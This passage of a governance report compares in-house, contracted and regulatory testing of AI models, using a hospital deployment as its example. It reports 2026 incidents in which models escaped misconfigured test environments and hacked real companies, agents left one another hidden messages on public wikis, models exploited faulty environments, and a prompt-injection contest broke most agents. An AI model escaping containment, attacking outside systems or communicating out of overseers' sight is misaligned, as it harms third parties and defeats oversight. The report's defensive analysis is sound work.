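External testers bring a wider range of knowledge than an in-house team. OpenAI has invited them since DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode, for instance, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. The hospital's staff have the opposite problem to OpenAI's, since they know plenty about medicine but probably very little about attacking language models. Vadlamani and colleagues add that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in a controlled test.

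A public competition is the broadest form of outsourced testing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces, trying more ideas than any in-house team could in that time. They used prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

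The contest was also cheap for what it produced. The prize fund was $171,800, or just under $3 per successful attack. That figure excludes the organisers' staff and computing costs, and many of the successful attacks were probably variations on the same trick. Ahmad and colleagues describe expert external testing as resource-intensive. A permanent specialist at the salaries METR advertises would cost the hospital several hundred thousand dollars a year, which makes sense only if there is enough testing to keep that person busy.

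Vendors usually hire outside testers for their independence, because an employee who finds a serious fault a week before launch has to report it to colleagues who want to launch. Payment weakens that independence, since a contractor may want the next contract. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) call for vendors to accept reports from people they neither employ nor selected, through programmes modelled on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. These testers don't risk losing a contract, but they have only the access a customer has.

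In-house staff can test a change on the day it happens, whereas a contractor first needs a contract, an account and a briefing. But once these are in place, a contractor can work very fast. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for the company's evaluations of unreleased models, each of which involves thousands of simulations. Working that fast is a problem if it leaves nobody time to check the set-up.

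A company can more easily retain what it learns from security testing when its own staff do the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe cycles in which testers break a system, engineers repair it and the testers try again. Microsoft has also published PyRIT, the software its testers use, so an attack invented for one product is available for the next. A client learns from a contractor's report what went wrong, but the contractor keeps the skill of finding it. Contractors do bring experience from other clients that an in-house team cannot get. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) argues for outside partners on similar grounds, saying that they offer more diverse test environments than the company could build alone, though it also describes how one of those environments failed.

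### One contractor and four vendors

Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which AI models attempt hacking exercises. The exercises measure what a malicious user could do with a model, so vendors usually switch off the safeguards in the customer version. It emerged in 2026 that some of these simulated networks had an open connection to the internet. Models that had been told they had no internet access broke into real companies' systems, in most cases mistaking them for part of the exercise.

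Four vendors have confirmed incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published their own accounts. Meta's comes from Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) and from a spokesperson's statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Google's comes from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) and Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

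| Vendor | What its models did | How it describes Irregular's part | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January | A "misunderstanding" between the two companies left the connection open, and neither knew | 30 July for three, September for the fourth |
| OpenAI | Broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name | A misconfiguration in the test environment, which Irregular reported on 29 July | 4 August |
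| Meta | Muse Spark broke into one company | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and, Google says, stopped each time once it realised they were real | Google worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

In its statement, Meta blamed the error on Irregular alone. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were entirely its own. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests began or watched the logs while they ran. Google said it had seen no need to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That may be true of the model, but the test environment had not worked as intended, and the contractor's other customers would have wanted to know.

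In Irregular's first public response, a spokesperson told Axios that the company appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" and was still investigating, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Irregular gave a fuller account in August, saying that it had unintentionally left internet access open. It said it normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but had missed a little-known domain. It had since disabled the evaluation, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties were told. When Google's incidents became public in September, Irregular said it had fixed all known issues on its side weeks earlier and had informed the affected vendors in late July. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had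 corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

Irregular deserves credit for the same-day correction, but it came months after the first break-in. If Anthropic's dates are right, a model got out of one of these environments in January, and others followed in the spring.

Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how much went wrong. Irregular says the problem originated in a single evaluation scenario and that the vendors' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both accounts can be true if "the same underlying issue" means the open connection, but then that issue affected several scenarios, and Irregular explains only one of them in detail. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking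 postmortem* reports that Irregular did not give a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one, and that an outside reader could not disprove anything in Irregular's post.

### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 random runs from that set would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

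Another reason, according to Irregular, is that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks because attacking is the task, so ordinary monitoring software raises an alarm at nearly everything. The break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. The difficulty is real, but Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, told The Record that it seemed like a problem to solve before selling the service. A monitor that reported any traffic leaving the simulated network would not have had to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

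The fourth incident took far more work to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, and that the January case was not discovered until August. Neither a hospital nor most testing firms could repeat such a search.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and told Irregular its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. Four competitors had hired the same specialist, so one faulty set-up affected them all, and at least one of them received a warning only after another had investigated. Longpre and colleagues had asked for shared channels for reporting flaws that may affect several companies. They were thinking of flaws in models, but a flaw in a shared contractor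 can also affect several companies.

### Anthropic stops and restarts its outside tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. Internal evaluations resumed after a short pause, but external ones took longer. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that they were running again. The company conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It had spent the spring strengthening its own systems, but said this work had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

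It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should confirm this before each evaluation. The model should first try to escape the environment under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester should also check that the exercise can be completed, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look for another one. Testers should instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that there is no internet access, as earlier prompts did. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should watch the run and end it if the model crosses them.

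These rules are sensible, and most cost little. They do not apply to customers who use Anthropic's models with the safeguards on, so the hospital would have to write its own version into any testing contract.

UK AISI, another outside tester, took days rather than months to notice an incident that summer, in a test where it had deliberately given models internet access. According to OpenAI, the evaluation started on 25 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection. It counted 19 events, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October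 that most of its evaluation work could resume. The institute deserves credit for detecting the problem quickly, but the models it was testing had still acted against real people, and it could have had the added safeguards in place from the start.

### Secrets on someone else's computers

A contractor can also leak a client's confidential information. METR divides its data into four categories by sensitivity. The third includes outputs of unreleased models and access keys for models without safeguards. The fourth covers matters such as architecture, release dates and incidents inside AI companies. An attacker who gained access to data in the fourth category could learn the secrets of several competing companies.

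METR's two security incidents in 2026 stopped short of that, as far as it knows, but the second came closer than the first, in which credits were stolen. While attackers were probing METR's systems in May, a query tool on its public website had a bug that let users reach unpublished evaluation data. The database also contained some outputs from sensitive models by mistake. METR took the tool down early in the attack, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. Its logs show no sign that the attackers had found it.

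METR also used an outside security firm, Calif, to check its findings about the March theft and its wider defences. A specialist in testing AI models can still be an ordinary customer for network security. METR's published account is a good model for what a client should hope to receive because it describes what the attackers could have reached, which many companies leave out.

### Failures at home

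In-house testing would not have prevented the summer's largest incident, which happened during OpenAI's own test. Agents in that test escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face. Willison describes a second case, in which agents that OpenAI was training on web research left one another thousands of messages on public wikis over several weeks. Four outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, discovered the messages.

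Anthropic's review of its internal evaluations found several misconfigured environments that models had taken advantage of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. It also found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long. Inside knowledge of the system did not help in those cases and may have hurt, since people who see many false alarms from a familiar system learn to ignore them.

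These incidents can't show whether in-house or outsourced testing is safer. Nobody has published how many tests of each kind are run, and companies decide for themselves what to disclose. Google, for example, stayed silent for four months. Irregular's customers also gave it some of the riskiest work, with safeguards off and models instructed to attack. The incidents do show that a vendor still bears the risk when it outsources testing. When Anthropic's model broke into a stranger's database, Anthropic had to telephone the owner.

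### A mixed rule from finance

European financial regulation already combines internal and external testing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union since January 2025. Article 24 requires all but the smallest firms to test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers can be employees or outsiders as long as they are independent, and a firm that uses employees must give them enough resources and avoid conflicts of interest.

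Article 26 adds a harder test for firms that the authorities select. At least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval, testers attack the firm's live systems as a real attacker would. A firm can use its own staff, but it must hire external testers for every third test. Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly as "significant" must always use external testers.

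Article 27 requires external testers to have proven expertise, certification or a formal code of conduct, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. A firm that wants to use internal testers needs approval from its authority, which must check the resources available for testing and any conflicts of interest. The firm must still buy its threat intelligence (research on who might attack and how) from an outside provider. This condition is sensible because employees tend to imagine the attacks that their own defences were built to stop.

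Under DORA's schedule of a test every three years, with outside testers for every third test, nine years can pass between external tests. That may be tolerable for a bank whose own testers work under a regulator's supervision, but it would be far too long for a hospital using a model that the vendor may replace several times a year. DORA does not apply to the hospital, and its tests concern resistance to attack, so they would not catch bad dosing advice either. But the hospital could keep the ratio and shorten the interval, testing every quarter and hiring outsiders for every third round, so that an external team examined the product every nine months. It should bring the external round forward whenever the product gains a new tool, such as the ability to place drug orders.

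Article 26 of DORA also allows a supplier to hire an external tester itself for a pooled test, directed by one of the participating firms, where a test by one customer could disrupt the service for others or expose their data. Several hospital groups that use the same vendor could propose a pooled test too. They would share the cost, and the vendor might take a joint request more seriously than one from a single hospital.

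### Who should do what at the hospital

The hospital's division of work follows from what each group can see:

| Question | Who should answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dosing advice safe? | The hospital's pharmacists, with an outside statistician to check the sample | Questions from real use, and the live system with its filters on |
| Does the product fetch the right documents and respect staff permissions? | The hospital's IT staff | Logs, the document store and the list of tools |
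| Has the service changed since the last test? | The hospital's IT staff, every month | Saved prompts and answers |
| Can an attacker get in through the surrounding software, or by hiding instructions in a patient file? | A contractor | A sealed copy of the product with invented patients |
| Did our records enter the training data? What does the vendor add to our prompts, and which model answers? | The vendor | A search of its own data and systems |

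One permanent employee should own the whole programme. This person has to know the product, keep the test questions and check that somebody repairs the faults the contractor finds, but doesn't have to be an expert in attacking models. Otherwise the hospital would pay to discover the same faults again at every external round. The owner also has to preserve evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend saving copies of the document store, the logs and the settings in force, because all of these change. If a patient is harmed, the hospital will need to know what state the system was in at the time.

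The contractor should do the work that hospital staff are unlikely to do well, such as prompt injection and penetration testing, but should not touch live patient records. A competition would find more attacks than one contractor, but a hospital has little experience of running one, and inviting strangers to attack anything close to a clinical system is a bad idea. The hospital could instead ask whether its vendor's model has been tested in a competition.

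The 2026 incidents suggest that the contract should require the contractor to prove before each run that the copy is sealed, and to watch the run as it happens. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that if the contractor discovers months later that it had set up its tests wrongly, the client should be able to find out whether its own runs were affected. The contractor can promise this only if it keeps a record of the settings for each run, so the hospital should ask for that record too.

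If the product can act by itself, for example by messaging patients, the hospital also needs to be able to stop it, and can rehearse doing so as it would for a power cut. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary US guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations, to prepare ways of shutting an agent down quickly, and to hold drills.

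No contractor can answer the last row of the table, however good it is. For that, the hospital needs somebody at the vendor who is obliged to reply. A clause might read:

> The Vendor appoints [name and role] as technical contact and [name and role] as deputy. Within ten working days of a written question about the model version, training data, system prompt or request routing, the contact will either answer it or state in writing that the Vendor declines to answer. Each answer will be dated and will state who checked, what they checked and which version it covers. If the Vendor learns that an earlier answer was wrong, or that a security incident at the Vendor or one of its testing contractors affects the service, the contact will tell the Hospital within two working days. If the contact leaves, the Vendor will name a replacement within five working days.

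The time limits are negotiable, and a vendor with thousands of customers will probably try to replace the named person with a support address. The hospital could accept a shared mailbox for routine questions, but it should insist on a named engineer for training data and incidents.

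## Laws, contracts and technical tools for wider access

The hospital gets its named engineer only if the vendor agrees to the contract clause. A law could take that choice away from the vendor, but a duty to be audited is different from a right of access. Under a duty to be audited, a company must hire an auditor or let one in. It might comply by choosing an agreeable firm and giving it an ordinary customer account. A right of access lets the auditor demand specific things, such as the model's weights or training records. New York City's law on hiring tools imposes the duty without giving the auditor a right to see inside the model.

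### A right that belongs to the regulator

The European Union has created a right of access, but only its own regulator can use it. That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Act lets the office evaluate a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude when a company's answers to a request for information are not enough to judge whether it is obeying the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, perhaps after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

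The EU's powers to inspect AI models and block their access to the market took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that the Commission can ask for the weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can also ask for everything the company's own employees can reach. No voluntary arrangement described so far gives this much access, since even METR's team at Anthropic cannot see the architecture.

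Some of the rules address problems that have spoiled earlier tests. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the service, so a vendor can't restrict testers to a low rate of queries. It can also make the vendor switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the vendor to recognise test queries or train its next model to pass the tests.

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and a vendor can dispute whether it does. If the Commission requested a model's weights to check whether the model treats two groups equally, the vendor could point out that full access barely improved the fairness audits run by Goyal and colleagues. The list doesn't mention training data, though it is open-ended and some employees can presumably read the data.

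When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the vendor or any other AI vendor over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule an expert out. An automatic ban would exclude METR, Apollo Research and most other experienced evaluators, because they work under agreements with vendors. The vendor can object to an expert, but only on grounds such as a lack of independence.

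The hospital can't use Article 92. If it is in the EU and builds its own product on the model, it may count as a "downstream provider", and the Act lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a reporting channel for them. A complaint doesn't oblige the office to investigate, and one hospital's worry about discharge letters may not be a high priority.

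### What the EU has done with its powers

The Commission's public steps so far have been requests for information, which come before an Article 92 evaluation. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summaries of training content that the Act requires. Those summaries could help publishers but probably not the hospital, because a summary of sources is unlikely to list a batch of discharge letters.

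OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about the summer's break-ins. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation and noted doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on Euronews' reporting, explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubted that the Act applied. When the Hardwareluxx article appeared, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

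The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the present rules don't cover testing. A court may eventually have to decide. If the parliamentarians are right, the regulator's powers would be strongest over models already on sale and much weaker over the unreleased models behind the worst incidents of 2026.

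American law can also hinder outside audits. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A large fine is a poor way to secure access when the vendor's own government forbids it to comply.

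The AI Office has about 125 staff, and Benifei says this is nowhere near enough. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Such environments could help with security, but the office still needs people who know what to look for in a set of weights.

### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

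Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, whose safety and security chapter requires them to be audited. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the central promise that signatories will ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own. Independent here means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator that has a large joint business with the vendor, as Accenture has with Anthropic, might not meet that definition.

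A company is exempt from using outside evaluators only if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

The first exception in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has fairly strict conditions. The company compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable, or which was on the market before the Code. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company also must not know of any change in design or safeguards that would make the model more dangerous. A minor update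 could pass, but a new flagship model shouldn't, because vendors build flagships to score higher.

The second exception is more worrying while evaluators are scarce. A vendor that offers five days' access at short notice may truthfully report that no suitable evaluator was free. If the AI Office accepted that as a reasonable effort, vendors could use the shortage as an excuse for not testing and would have less reason to help end it. The office could instead ask when the vendor began looking, how many evaluators it approached and what terms it offered.

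The Code is also vague about how much access evaluators should get. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists activations, gradients and model versions with the fewest safeguards as examples of "adequate" access. But the glossary, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, says "appropriate" measures can follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what the providers of such models accept as best, which gives vendors a large part in setting the standard they have to meet. Charnock and colleagues think best practice currently matches their lowest access level, black-box access with minimal information. A vendor could cite that reading against an evaluator who relies on the summary's examples.

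Companies had lobbied for flexibility. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that a draft went far beyond existing norms because it would have given evaluators enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. The submission accurately described those norms, under which companies give selected assessors access with strict confidentiality, but the drafters were trying to change them.

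### American rules

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify. Even when an incident must be reported, the report goes to the state, and outside testers gain no right to examine the model. Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier companies, but they are not yet law.

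The White House Accord is voluntary, so an assessor who is refused a document under it can complain publicly but can't force the company to produce it. Embedded evaluators can't force a company to produce documents under its terms either, even where those terms are generous.

### Permission to test

The standard terms of service that bind most outside testers can forbid the most useful tests. A tester who tries to get a model to reveal its hidden prompt, or who runs a few thousand attacks, looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. The vendor can close the tester's account and may sue for breach of contract if the tester publishes the results.

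Evaluators with better access usually have bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues, who use that term, recommend standard terms of engagement, partly to prevent vendors from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Charnock and colleagues report that one voluntary standard, AEF-1, already calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". That wording is a sensible starting point for a contract, although vendors and auditors could dispute the meaning of "sufficient", just as they could with "appropriate".

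A safe harbour is a promise, by a vendor or in a statute, not to punish people who test in good faith. It has to cover account bans as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who is locked out of the service can't finish the work. OpenAI gave UK AISI this account protection by disabling the mechanism that would have banned the institute's accounts. Independent researchers would need the same protection without first having to become government partners.

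Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to be narrow. Testers would have to follow established good practice, and the protection should not create a "liability gap", in which someone is harmed and nobody is responsible. The summer's incidents show why these limits matter. If an outside test lets a model break into a stranger's database, the vendor can promise not to sue the tester, but it has no right to waive the stranger's claim. The EU has a related gap because it shelved rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm.

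The hospital can negotiate some of this access before it buys. Its contract should permit security tests and monthly comparisons of answers, name the accounts used for them, and require the vendor to call before suspending any of those accounts. It should also allow the hospital to report dangerous results to regulators and other hospitals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audit requirements into their own purchasing rules, especially in health and defence. A national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals could probably get terms that no single hospital group could, without waiting for a new law.

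### Ways to examine weights without taking them away

Even a vendor that wants to cooperate has good reason not to hand over the weights. Several tools let a tester analyse them while the vendor keeps control:

| Tool | What it keeps secret | What the tester still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Documents and weights stay on the vendor's premises | That the vendor put the right material in the room |
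| Remote analysis interface | The tester gets results but can't copy the weights | That the vendor ran the analysis properly, on the right model |
| Secure enclave | Vendor and tester can hide their data from each other | The chip's maker, and the match with the model on sale |
| Cryptographic proof | The weights, even from the person checking the proof | That the model is any good |

A secure room is the least technical option. Testers read documents or use a computer on the vendor's premises, with an escort and usually without their own devices. Charnock and colleagues point out that such rooms are routine in other industries, and METR and Redwood's trial at OpenAI worked in much the same way. Testers have to travel and may have to work without their usual software, and the vendor has to supervise them. Testers can also remember confidential details after they leave.

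EU law has a well-developed procedure for giving outside experts access to confidential documents. When the Commission prepares to fine an AI company, the Commission's file may contain other firms' secrets that the company needs for its defence. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted file, sometimes only at the Commission's premises, but can't pass the contents to their client. The Commission can require anyone claiming confidentiality to justify each claim, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe each redaction. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. These rules limit redaction much more strictly than AI companies' evaluation contracts do, and evaluators could reasonably ask for similar terms.

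With a remote interface, the tester sends a program to the vendor's machines. The program might ask the model 200 questions, record the activations in one layer and train a lie detector on them. The tester receives the results, but the weights stay on the vendor's machines. If the vendor sets no limits on the program, the tester has what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

The vendor can limit leaks by capping how much data the interface returns. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes in all. If the interface returns at most one gigabyte during the whole audit, the tester can copy no more than about 0.5% of the weights. If the model's width is 8,192, the activations for one token in one layer take about 16 kilobytes, so a gigabyte covers roughly 60,000 tokens, or 200 replies of 300 tokens each. The lie detectors tested by Goyal and colleagues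 did well with fewer replies than that. The sizes here are invented, but they suggest that an audit can be useful even under a tight cap.

A cap doesn't protect small secrets. A model's width is a single number, and a clever training method might fit in a paragraph. A vendor may therefore want to approve each program before it runs, which slows the work and shows the vendor what the tester is looking for. A dishonest vendor could also run the program on a cleaner model and return those results.

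A **secure enclave** is a sealed area of a computer chip. The chip encrypts whatever is inside, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The vendor loads the model's weights, the tester loads the questions, and both agree beforehand on what information may leave the enclave. The chip then signs a certificate stating which software ran. The vendor never learns the questions, so it can't train the next model on them. A hospital could also test with real patient letters if it trusted the enclave.

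Researchers have found ways into some sealed chips. The certificate also covers only what happened inside the enclave, so nobody can use it to tell whether customers get the same model unless the vendor serves them from enclaves too. Charnock and colleagues, citing Trask and colleagues (2024), add that all the parties have to be online at once.

**Cryptographic proofs** could show that the model on sale is the one that was audited. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer, it can then supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced that answer from that question. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. If the auditor tested the model with the same commitment, a customer would know that the vendor hadn't swapped it. None of the nine vendors surveyed by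 Abraham and Bucknall offers any way to confirm this.

The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Charnock and colleagues say that these tools need to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. The vendor might not have to prove every answer, though. It could record all its answers, and the hospital could then demand proofs for 60 of them, picked at random. If all 60 checked out, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 5% for the share of answers that came from another model. The vendor would have to lock its records before it knew which answers the hospital would pick.

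A valid proof does not show that the answer is safe. A model with a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described would still produce valid proofs, even for answers its owner had secretly sold. The proof also covers only what the vendor commits to, so a hidden system prompt or a router could still change the service unless the commitment included them.

In principle, a vendor could also commit to its training data and prove that the model came from it. The hospital could then ask for proof that a particular letter was absent. But a search for exact matches would miss a copy with the patient's name removed, so the hospital would still need someone who knows how the vendor cleaned the text.

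### How far the tools answer the vendors' objection

Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably reduce the risks to trade secrets and personal data to an acceptable level. That seems right for theft of the weights, because supervised rooms and capped interfaces can be built with existing technology.

The objection is stronger when the finding itself is secret, as with the reasons for Anthropic's faster research, because an enclave cannot protect a finding once it appears in a public report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and a summary to everyone else. They also propose having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust that system as well.

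None of this justifies withholding facts that would be of little use to a competitor. Without revealing how to build a better model, an engineer could tell the hospital whether its discharge letters were in the training data, which system prompt the model received last Tuesday, or whether a router had sent a child's dosing question to a weaker model.
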